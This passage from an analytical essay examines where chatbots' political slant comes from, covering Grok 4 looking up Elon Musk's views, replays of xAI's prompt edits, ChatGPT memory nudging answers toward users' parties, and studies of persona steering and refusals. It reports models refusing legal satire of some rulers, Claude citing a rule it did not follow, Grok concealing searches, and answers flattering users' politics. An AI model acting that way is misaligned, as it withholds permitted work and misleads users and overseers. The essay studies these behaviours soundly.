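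Anthropic replies that it has trained Claude on such traits since early 2024, before Trump returned to office. Outsiders can't check when the company first used each trait, but Fortune points out that Anthropic was already describing tests of its election answers in February 2024. Sam Altman said even earlier, in 2023, that OpenAI would try to make ChatGPT's default version as neutral as possible. So the pressure of 2025 probably didn't create the policy of balance, but it may well have influenced how much effort the companies put into it, which complaints they addressed first and how much they publicized the results.

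An instruction written with this kind of motive can still be fair. A rule that Claude should treat every candidate with the same effort and tone would protect Democrats as much as Republicans, whoever prompted Anthropic to write it. Trump's order also made some Democrats fear that chatbots would tilt to the right, and paired tests could detect that as readily as a tilt to the left.

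## Political behaviour that no published instruction explains

Anthropic's rules about candidates show what the company wanted from Claude in an election week, but chatbots also behave politically in ways that no known instruction asks for. The best-documented example is Grok 4, which began consulting the opinions of xAI's owner.

### Grok 4 looks up Elon Musk

On 10 July 2025, the day after xAI released Grok 4, users were posting evidence that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, followed these posts to one by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. He then reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt, with a prompt that began "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and demanded a one-word answer.

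In its displayed reasoning, Grok first wrote that it had no personal opinions. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". In another user's chat, the reasoning included the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered", according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. Users saw this in fresh chats, so earlier messages can't explain it.

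The Decoder reports similar searches on abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, but none when somebody asked for the best type of mango. The wording also mattered. When Willison changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. The subject was the same, so asking for Grok's own opinion seems to have triggered the search for Musk's. Even then, Grok did not always look for Musk's views. For one user, it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

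### Why a hidden order is unlikely

Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and for the instructions to its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. The prompt allowed Grok to reveal its guidelines if a user explicitly asked, which he took as a sign that xAI wasn't hiding anything. This is only modestly reassuring, because xAI soon blamed the Hitler posts on instructions missing from its published history. Grok's inconsistency is better evidence against a hidden instruction. An order to consult Musk on controversial subjects would probably have applied to the "who should one" wording as well, and would not have made Grok search for its own old posts.

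The prompt identified the model as Grok 4, built by xAI, and the model had learned in training that Musk owned xAI. Willison's best guess was that when Grok was asked for an opinion it didn't have, it inferred that it should look for Musk's. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The company had an interest in this explanation because it cleared xAI of ordering the searches, but Willison had reached it four days earlier without the company's help.

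Mike Masnick reads the episode very differently in Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), calling the searches "deliberate deception", partly because the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had noticed Grok trying to hide them. But a model can conceal a search without being told to, and Willison could see every query by expanding the reasoning. Masnick's objection to the result is stronger. Whatever the cause, a user who wanted an independent answer could get one that followed the views of the company's owner.

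The prompt may still have contributed. In the chat that ended with "Palestine", Grok's reasoning cited the guideline about finding diverse sources before Grok searched for its own views. That guideline and the line about who built Grok could therefore have combined with what the model had learned about Musk to produce behaviour that neither line specified. xAI could have tested this by deleting each line in turn and counting the searches, but it published no such test.

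### A prompt as a repair

In a developer's comment added to Grok's prompt by 13 July and reproduced by The Decoder, xAI wrote that forming preferences from the developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Yet the fix it announced on 15 July was the prompt line against relying on the beliefs of Musk or xAI. That line instructed Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and that it should give its own reasoned view if a user asked about such beliefs.

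Starting with the quicker fix made sense, but the success of such a fix doesn't show what caused the behaviour. When a company adds a prohibition and the behaviour stops, the cause could still have been an earlier instruction, the model's training or something else, whereas a line whose deletion stops the behaviour probably contributed to it. xAI also changed several things at once. According to BusinessGhana, the update seems to have removed a line about Grok's "fantastic" dry sense of humour and added others about finding diverse sources. Without counts from before and after each edit, nobody can say how much effect the line about Musk had.

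The repair also worked only where the prompt included the rule, so a developer using the same model through the API with a different prompt could have got the old behaviour, unless xAI inserted the rule there too. The rule was still in the extracted prompt of Grok 4.2, so xAI either hadn't fully fixed the model by then or kept the rule as a precaution.

Without the searches, any deference to Musk would be harder to detect. Users had been able to open Grok's reasoning and see his name in the query. A model's "independent analysis" comes from its training, which may include a great many of Musk's opinions. If Grok had learned to favour them, it could now do so without a search, and its reasoning might not show it. There is no evidence that this happened.

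### What ChatGPT remembers about a voter

A chatbot's answers can also shift towards the user's politics. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without a request from the user. About half included psychological insights about the person. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) describe how a model forms an implicit, often stereotyped picture of the user from such information. A model might therefore infer the politics of a user who has never mentioned a party but has mentioned a church, a union or a pickup truck.

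Princeton researchers measured the political effect in the last days before the 2026 midterms. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November, participants installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT about the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Participants also told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT.

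The extension submitted each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers together in random order, without being told which had used memory.

The repeats let the researchers subtract the ordinary variation between ChatGPT's answers:

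memory effect = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers under the same setting

Answers with memory differed from answers without it by slightly more, on average, than two answers without memory differed from each other. This extra difference, the effect of memory, was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. It was largest for questions about the news.

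The answers also moved towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the first result (p < 0.05, against p < 0.001). The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, although Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes their finding that answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter. The researchers think most of the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

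Two of the published examples show how much the changes varied. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer scored 0 without memory and −3 with memory, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug costs, the answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Both answers moved towards the user's side, but only the Republican's became more balanced. These are single cases, and chance may account for part of each change.

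If an AI judge scores every answer half a point too far to the left, the error cancels out when the researchers compare its scores for the four answers. A bigger worry is that an answer mentioning the user's job probably used memory, and recognising this may affect the judge's score. The figures are also preliminary, and people willing to install the extension may not be typical users.

The audit may understate the total effect of personalisation. Even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's name, approximate location and records of how they use the product, so the researchers' baseline still included some personalisation.

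An average shift of 0.1 points is too small for a user to notice. A conventional test could also easily miss it, because the answers move in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans and can cancel out in an overall average. An unseen instruction in ChatGPT's prompt about how to use memory may contribute, but an instruction identical for everybody could produce this pattern only through what ChatGPT had learned about each person.

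### Reluctance to criticise certain rulers

Training can give a model political tendencies that appear for every user. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by a Meta trust, published a study of how willing models are to criticise governments. *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), the Associated Press' account of the study, reports that Claude would make a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand or China's leader.

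For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers sent ten models from six companies seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent the requests in March 2026, through cloud services and from an Australian internet address. They repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 usable responses.

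When they asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
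| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The gap did not appear in every kind of political request. Models refused to give a yes-or-no opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries, and they refused nearly all requests involving violence. When they did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, and 57% of those answers mentioned risk in their reasoning. Concern for a protester's safety is a respectable motive, but it is a poor reason to refuse to write someone in Australia a limerick mocking a foreign king, which is legal there.

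### Telling training from instructions

The Board says it can't determine the cause. The researchers gave every model the same system prompt: "You are a helpful assistant. Follow the user's instructions exactly." This names no country and, if anything, discourages refusals. They also switched off the cloud services' optional safety filters. Neither those filters nor a consumer app's prompt can therefore explain the results, although a company might still insert hidden text ahead of API requests, as OpenAI and xAI have done.

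Hidden text is especially unlikely for Llama and the two DeepSeek models, because their developers release them for download and the Board used copies that Google hosted. The gap of about 30 percentage points presumably came from the models themselves. The clearest difference between a trained tendency and an instructed one is that the trained tendency remains when someone else runs the model under another prompt, while an instruction applies only in the product that includes it.

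Timing also helps show whether a behaviour comes from training or instructions, as it did with Grok's "white genocide" replies, because a trained behaviour normally lasts until the company releases a new version. Consistency is a weaker clue because instructions, like training, don't always produce consistent behaviour.

The models' own explanations do not help identify the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer criticising Turkey's president on the grounds that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country". But it made all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles, so the instruction it described probably doesn't exist.

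The results for Taiwan suggest that the models weren't simply applying local law. Taiwan protects political speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, higher than one country that jails critics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. A plausible explanation is that much of its training data treats Taiwan as sensitive because of the dispute with China. Post-training that rewards caution on sensitive subjects could then teach the model to refuse. The Board similarly suspects that training data produced the weaker patterns and post-training the more consistent ones.

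A separate study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, offers some support for the role of training data. The Associated Press reports that ChatGPT, when asked in English whether China is a democracy, said it isn't generally considered one. When asked in Chinese, it said the answer depended on the definition. An instruction that applied equally in both languages wouldn't explain the difference, but state-influenced Chinese writing in the training data could. The researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence chatbots. Censorship aimed at a country's own citizens can still affect a model, because developers train it on the text that remains after censorship.

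### How to diagnose a case

An investigator looking for the source of a political slant should change one layer at a time, ask the same questions repeatedly and subtract the variation that occurs when nothing changes. S(*p*, *r*, *m*) is the average slant of the answers, where *p*, *r* and *m* stand for the system prompt, retrieval and memory, and each is 1 when on and 0 when off. The baseline is S(0, 0, 0).

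| Comparison | What it isolates | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| S(1, 0, 0) − S(0, 0, 0) | The system prompt | Hidden text may remain when the prompt is gone |
| S(0, 1, 0) − S(0, 0, 0) | Retrieval, including the model's choice of searches | Search results change from day to day |
| S(0, 0, 1) − S(0, 0, 0) | Stored memory | Opposite shifts cancel unless scored towards each user's side |
| Same prompt with another company's name | Inference from identity | The model may recognise itself anyway |
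| Two model versions, everything else off | A change in training | The versions may differ in many ways |

Any slant in the baseline comes from training or the wording of the questions. An investigator can check the wording by asking each question from both political sides.

Changing one layer at a time will miss effects that need two. xAI's line of February 2025 about ignoring certain sources would do little with search off, because there would be no sources to ignore. To catch this, the investigator also has to measure S(1, 1, 0) and calculate

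S(1, 1, 0) − S(1, 0, 0) − S(0, 1, 0) + S(0, 0, 0)

If the result is clearly different from zero, the prompt and the search are affecting each other. Testing every combination of the three layers takes eight settings. Asking 50 questions ten times in each setting produces 4,000 answers, which is affordable through an API.

In an October 2026 test, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol through their APIs to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. But the two models' searches also returned different sources. Grok's returned a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and posts on X for 41%. The split could therefore come from training,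 retrieval or both. Repeating the test with search off would show which candidates the models choose without those pages, and giving both models the same pages would show whether they still disagree.

OpenAI objected that the API doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Two studies on subjects other than politics also found differences between APIs and chat interfaces. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that seven systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points lower in their chat interfaces than through the API, across nine tests of ability. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the chat version of GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often as the API version. Neither study identifies whether the prompt, the tools or the filters caused the difference, because all three can change between the API and the app.

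Outsiders can do more of this with some products than with others. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can switch memory off and repeat a question. With Grok or Claude, a researcher can add a published prompt to an API request and then remove it, though the production prompt may differ. Only OpenAI can remove ChatGPT's real prompt and leave everything else in place.

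## Grok's old prompts tested on the same 41 questions

*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, a *New York Times* analysis published in September 2025, tested how far xAI's published prompts had moved Grok's political answers. According to The Decoder, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago. Each time, they supplied a system prompt that xAI had used on an earlier date. They also asked the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without the consumer prompt, the same questions.

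The *Times* asked its questions repeatedly, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) puts the total in the thousands. Neither article gives the number of repeats per question or the method for scoring answers as left or right, so the size of the shifts is hard to judge.

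### More than half moved right, a third moved left

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a *Times* passage reproduced on the statistics blog FlowingData. The Decoder reports only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which doesn't show whether the updates moved those answers further left or failed to change them.

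The totals alone are not strong evidence of a push to the right. Of 41 questions, "more than half" means at least 21, and "about a third" means about 14. If the prompts had no effect and each answer that moved was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 31% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 14, roughly the most lopsided that fits the reported figures, would occur about 6% of the time. The sorting by subject is more convincing, because chance would not tend to move economic answers one way and social answers the other. By asking each question enough times, the *Times* could also have established whether individual answers had really changed.

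Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a method for separating a real change from chance. They ask a model the same questions several times under each of two prompts and use software to turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average the lists for each prompt and measure how similar the two averages are. Then they shuffle the answers to each question between the two groups at random and measure again, many times over:

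*p* = shuffles that leave the averages no more similar than the real grouping did ÷ all shuffles

The method classifies two prompts as different if *p* is below 0.05. In a trial with Grok 4's real system prompt, it was right about all 50 pairs, 37 with different prompts and 13 with identical ones. It doesn't measure which way the answers moved, so a newspaper would still need a separate score for left and right.

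### Which edit did what

The *Times* tested several prompts from a period of about two months, and the order of the edits helps to separate their effects.

| Date of prompt | xAI's change | Grok's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | An early published version | Declined to say whether left or right was more violent |
| 6 July | Presumed bias in media opinion and allowed "politically incorrect" claims | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
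| 8 July | Deleted the "politically incorrect" line | Probably the sharp move to the left that heise reports |
| 11 July | Told Grok to be more independent and not to trust secondary sources blindly | Right on over half the questions, left on about a third |

Heise places Grok's move to the left at the first update after the Hitler posts, but gives no date. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on the evening of those posts. If xAI changed nothing else in that update, the comparison is close to a test of that line alone, and the line had a considerable effect.

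The Decoder attributes most of Grok's changes to simple edits like "be politically incorrect", but xAI didn't restore that line to the bot's prompt until 15 July. The line therefore can't explain why the answers moved right again in the results for 11 July, unless the *Times* used the separate prompt file for Grok 4, which had kept it. The new instructions about independence and secondary sources are the more likely cause.

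Grok's answer on the number of genders changed abruptly over the same few days, from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two by 11 July, when it called the earlier idea "subjective fluff". Grok moved right on this social question, so the division by subject had exceptions.

Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later edits brought Grok closer to neutrality, whereas heise describes a drift to the right since May, interrupted only by the update after the Hitler posts. Both could be true if the prompt of 11 July was the furthest right and xAI then only partly reversed the shift.

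### Two answers through the versions

Reporters asked Grok whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok replied that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the July prompt, it answered that "data and analysis suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

In June, between the dates of those two prompts, the live bot told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be more deadly, which prompted Musk's complaint about "legacy media". This doesn't strictly contradict the July answer, because one group could be responsible for more incidents and the other for more deaths. But a reader who saw only the June answer would get the opposite impression from one who saw only the July answer.

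The live bot's answer in June is also hard to reconcile with the refusal in the replay of the May prompt. The user's wording, the search results or an edit to the prompt in between may explain the difference. A replay can therefore produce a refusal where people on X had recently got a definite answer.

When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation", according to WUSF (2025), a public radio station in Florida. eWeek reports that Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. The next morning, Grok's answer was low fertility rates, a danger Musk often warns about.

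No July instruction that xAI is known to have used mentions birth rates. The general lines about independence and the media may have been enough, if the model had already learned to associate that kind of scepticism with Musk's concerns. Alternatively, xAI may have added an unpublished line, or Grok may have looked up Musk's opinion, as Grok 4 was doing on some questions that month. Asking one model the question under each of the two published prompts would help to decide between these explanations. If fertility appeared only with the later prompt, xAI would not have needed a secret line about it. The "greatest threat" question is a matter of judgement, unlike the violence question, where answers can be checked against data. Grok's new answer is suspicious because it matched Musk's view so closely.

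### Grok without its consumer prompt

The business version, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", is the closest thing in the analysis to a baseline. It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices.

The comparison supports the claim that the prompt caused much of the slant, but it doesn't show that xAI intended every shift. Musk was complaining that Grok was too "woke", so his company had no obvious reason to move Grok's answers on abortion to the left. xAI probably didn't expect some of the effects of the wording it chose.

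"Neutral" also needs some care, because a model that resembles ChatGPT and Gemini may lean left. eWeek notes that studies cited by the *Times* found that both do. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a test by a company that makes model-evaluation software, placed Grok 4 left of centre, though it and Claude Opus 4 were the closest to neutral of the four models. Grok was also the most likely of the four to take extreme positions, so an average near the middle can come from strong answers on both sides that cancel out.

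The business version may also have included some instructions from xAI. 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that in Convovo's October 2026 test of midterm picks, every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see or remove. If xAI was adding similar text in 2025, the business version had a prompt after all. The comparisons between dated prompts would be less affected, because the same hidden text would have been present every time.

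### What the replay holds fixed

The test changes the prompt but keeps the model, the questions and the settings the same. If Grok consistently answers differently with the July prompt than with the May prompt, new training can't be the reason. Asking the live bot in May and again in July could not have ruled out new training, because xAI released Grok 4 in between.

The same feature limits the results. Running an old prompt on a newer model recreates only part of the old product, although The Decoder writes that the *Times* was "effectively recreating older behaviors". *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) indicates how much a new model can matter. It compares Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same scripted conversations about abortion and presenting the user as anything from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Among answers that took a position,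 the average score for strongly liberal users fell from about 9.2 to about 4.4. For strongly conservative users it rose from 0 to 0.8, although Grok 3 had given them only two such answers. Grok 3 therefore seems to have adjusted its position to suit the user far more than Grok 4.3 did, a difference that running old prompts on a single model would not reveal.

A replay also leaves out whatever xAI didn't publish, such as the old instructions that returned by accident on 7 July.

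These tests also lack live search. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) found that Grok relied heavily on the *New York Times* when asked about the 2026 Senate races. Convovo's results suggest that search can also greatly affect whether Grok answers. With search on, Grok refused 375 of 1,437 requests to pick a candidate. With search off and the candidates' names supplied, it refused all three requests in 441 of 479 races. Supplying the names was a second change, so search may not account for the whole difference.

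Finally, the bot on X answers people in the middle of arguments, while a survey question has no thread before it. How a question is written also affects the result. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared questions built from templates with questions written entirely by a language model. When the wording favoured one side, Grok 4.3's measured stance differed between the two methods by an average of 0.46 scale points, in no consistent direction. The *Times* used the same 41 questions throughout, so their wording can't have caused the shifts by itself, but different questions might have produced larger or smaller shifts.

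### Why one prompt moved answers in both directions

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the *Times* that a chatbot is "not that easy to control", eWeek reports. Part of the difficulty is training. Researchers attribute chatbots' left lean to training data with a global perspective and to post-training that rewards "kind and fair" answers. Such training could make Grok's answers on discrimination hard to shift, but it would not explain why many of them moved further left, as the *Times* found.

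An explanation that fits better is that the July instructions made Grok bolder as well as more right-wing. Write *L* for the lean a model has learned on some question, with negative numbers for the left, *b* for how openly it expresses that lean, and *c* for the push from the prompt. Then, roughly,

score = *bL* + *c*

In an invented example, Grok's learned lean is −2 on abortion and +1 on taxes, and a new prompt raises *b* from 0.3 to 0.8 and *c* from 0 to 0.2. The score on taxes rises from 0.3 to 1.0, but the score on abortion falls from −0.6 to −1.4, even though the increase in *c* pushes every answer to the right. Kröger and Barkett cite many studies in which models were liberal on social issues and often libertarian on economic ones, which is the pattern this explanation requires. The explanation would also account for heise's report that the gap between subjects widened, and for the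 milder answers of the business version. It doesn't explain why the answer on gender switched sides.

Another possibility is that Grok moved in a single direction that a left–right scale can't represent. For example, more libertarian answers might oppose both higher taxes and abortion bans, and a scorer would record one shift to the right and one to the left. This explanation fits discrimination less well, because libertarians usually object to laws against it.

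The prompt also contained several instructions, and different ones may have affected different subjects. Grok might have given less weight to newspaper commentary when asked about public spending, but drawn on research when asked about discrimination and accepted the evidence of it. With so few questions, some of the moves to the left may also have been due to chance.

The most likely main cause seems to be boldness combined with political leans the model had learned. Grok's mixed politics also outlasted the July prompts. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people judged models' answers to 200 prompts from Reddit users. Grok was the only model whose default answers didn't lean liberal overall, but its lean still switched from issue to issue.

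Anyone with API access could test whether boldness is responsible by giving Grok an instruction with no political content, such as to answer without hedging. If it is, Grok's answers on abortion should move left and its answers on taxes should move right.

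## Controlled experiments on how far prompts move political answers

The *New York Times* replay could test only xAI's edits to one chatbot. Researchers who write their own prompts can give the same ones to several companies' models and vary the strength of the political instruction. They measure steerability, meaning how far a model's answers move from the baseline when its instructions change. Their results range from almost complete control to almost none, largely because the studies used different kinds of prompts and allowed different kinds of answers.

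### Seven models and twelve personas

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), Bućan, Sočec and colleagues at the University of Zagreb tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max over two days in May 2026. They replaced the default system prompt with one of 12 persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as someone with a described outlook. The personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths. The strongest authoritarian persona includes the phrase "Order sanctified, control as salvation". A baseline condition had no persona.

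Each model then responded to 70 political statements from an online quiz by choosing one of five labels, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". The quiz converts the answers into scores from 0 to 100 on several scales. A score of 100 is furthest left on the economic scale and most progressive on the social scale, where 0 is most traditional. The team ran every combination ten times, which gave 7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 answers.

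### Dividing the variation between prompts and models

The scores varied a great deal, and the team wanted to know how much of this came from the prompt and how much from the choice of model. They used a variance decomposition, which is easiest to follow with a small example. Suppose that two models get these economic scores under three prompts (all invented):

| | Left-wing persona | No persona | Right-wing persona | Average |
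|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 62 | 20 | 58 |
| Model B | 80 | 58 | 24 | 54 |
| Average | 86 | 60 | 22 | 56 |

To get the total variation, subtract the overall average of 56 from each of the six scores, square the differences and add them up. The result is 4,232, which divides into three parts:

- **Prompts.** The three prompt averages differ from 56 by 30, 4 and −34. Square these, add them, and double the result because each average covers two scores. That gives 4,144, or 97.9% of the total.
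- **Models.** The two model averages differ from 56 by 2 and −2. Square these, add them, and triple the result because each average covers three scores. That gives 24, or 0.6%.
- **Interaction.** The remaining 64, or 1.5%, arises because the models respond differently to the same prompts. Model A moves 72 points between the two personas and Model B only 56.

In the Zagreb experiment, the prompt accounted for 88.2% of the variance on the economic scale and 93.1% on the social scale. The model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%, and the interaction between prompt and model for 8.4% and 5.1%. There was also some random variation between repeats. Companies' models therefore differed more in how they responded to a persona than in their average positions.

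### How far each model moved

Bućan and colleagues also gave each model a dispersion score, which is its average distance from its own baseline. Write *e* for a model's economic score and *w* for its social score, with a subscript *p* for a persona and 0 for the baseline. Then

dispersion = average over the 12 personas of √((*e*ₚ − *e*₀)² + (*w*ₚ − *w*₀)²)

If a persona moves a model from 60 to 30 on the economic scale and from 65 to 25 on the social scale, the straight-line distance between the two positions is 50 points.

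| Model | Dispersion |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 33.3 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 24.0 |

The margins of error overlap so much that the exact order means little. Grok came fifth of the seven, so there is no sign here that xAI's model is unusually easy to steer with prompts.

The political content of the prompts, not their length, caused the movement. A nonpolitical persona of the same length as the strongest ones moved DeepSeek 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four strongest political personas.

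### Why models looked easier to push right

The strongest right-wing economic persona moved the models further than its left-wing counterpart did, by an average of 51.97 points compared with 37.76. But the models ended up closer to the left end of the economic scale under the left-wing persona (7.85 points away) than to the right end under the right-wing persona (11.48 points away). By that measure, they followed the left-wing instruction slightly more fully.

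The first pair of figures measures how far a model moved, and the second measures how close it came to its target. The two measures give different results because most of the models started left of centre. A model that starts at 65 has to move 54 points to reach 11 but only 27 to reach 92, even though 92 is nearer its end of the scale. Six of the seven models had baselines that were economically left and socially progressive. The seventh, Grok 4.3, was also socially progressive, but its economic score of 45.8 put it slightly to the right.

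The starting point doesn't explain everything. A third scale in the quiz runs from 0 for authority to 100 for liberty, and the average baseline there was about 56, which left nearly as much room to move toward liberty as toward authority. The strongest authoritarian persona lowered the models' scores by 49.9 points, about 89% of the available distance. The strongest libertarian persona raised them by 29.3 points, or about 67%. Bućan and colleagues point out that every persona moved the models in the intended direction, so none of the models resisted authoritarian instructions. But the models followed these instructions further than the libertarian ones, and the baseline accounts for little of the gap. The authoritarian text may simply have been more forceful.

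### Models' left-of-centre baselines

Other researchers have found similar starting points. For *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave political quizzes to 26 models, and 96.3% of the placements on the Political Compass fell in its libertarian-left quarter. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play over several turns instead of a quiz and found that seven of eight models leaned left. Grok's average was slightly to the right, but its scores varied so widely that this could be due to chance.

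Post-training probably contributes to the lean. Sakhawat and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3 before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. On an economic scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), the larger version moved from −0.49 to −4.24. But the smaller one moved only from −0.62 to −0.99, and the comparison covers only one model family.

Some of the lean may come from the quizzes. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that a model forced to agree or disagree may pick answers scored as progressive, even though it would list several perspectives if it could write freely. In the paper's own test, a model asked to complete open-ended sentences produced balanced output.

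But readers have noticed a lean in free-form answers too, so it is not just a product of multiple-choice questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. How large the lean looks depends on the test, and an answer that readers see as slanted isn't necessarily wrong.

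A baseline can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six leading models all leaned left on three standard questionnaires. When the researchers repeated the questions and introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, the answers changed considerably. Even with no introduction, a model's answers to a political questionnaire may already be adjusted to the sort of person likely to send one. If so, some of the distance measured in the Zagreb experiment reflects a baseline already adjusted to an assumed user.

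A score near the centre does not always indicate moderation. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight downloadable models with 300 variations of prompt, language and answer format. The smallest, a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, scored close to the centre under every persona, but its individual answers pointed in the expected direction only half the time, the rate random guessing would produce.

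### What happened under the most extreme prompts

Stronger wording didn't always move the models further. GPT-5, Grok and Gemini moved less under the most radical left-wing persona than under the middle one. Kimi and Qwen did the same on the economic scale alone. Bućan and colleagues call this saturation. They think it is evidence that the models weren't simply agreeing with the prompt, because a model doing that would keep moving as the prompt became more extreme.

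The researchers acknowledge that the questionnaire itself could also be responsible. A model playing a revolutionary who regards all wealth as theft might reject a modest tax reform because it leaves private property intact. A quiz could count that rejection as right-wing and give the model a lower score even though it played the role well.

The personas also made the models choose the neutral label less often. At baseline, they chose it for 37.9% of the statements. This fell to 1.9% under the most radical left-wing persona and to less than 1% under the strongest authoritarian and libertarian ones. Baseline rates ranged from 6.4% for Gemini to 81.6% for Qwen, so much of Qwen's high dispersion may come from taking sides where it previously took none, rather than from switching sides. Grok's July 2025 prompts may have had a similar effect if they made it bolder on every subject.

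Refusals were rare, but the best-known figure for them comes from a small test. The team gave DeepSeek three of the strongest personas and explicitly allowed it to refuse any statement. It refused 5 of 420 (1.19%). The team didn't repeat this test with the other six models, so the result doesn't show whether Claude or GPT-5 would have declined to play an authoritarian if given the option. In the main experiment, which didn't list refusal as an answer, only six refusals remained after the team retried the failed questions.

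### Instructions that moved more than they mentioned

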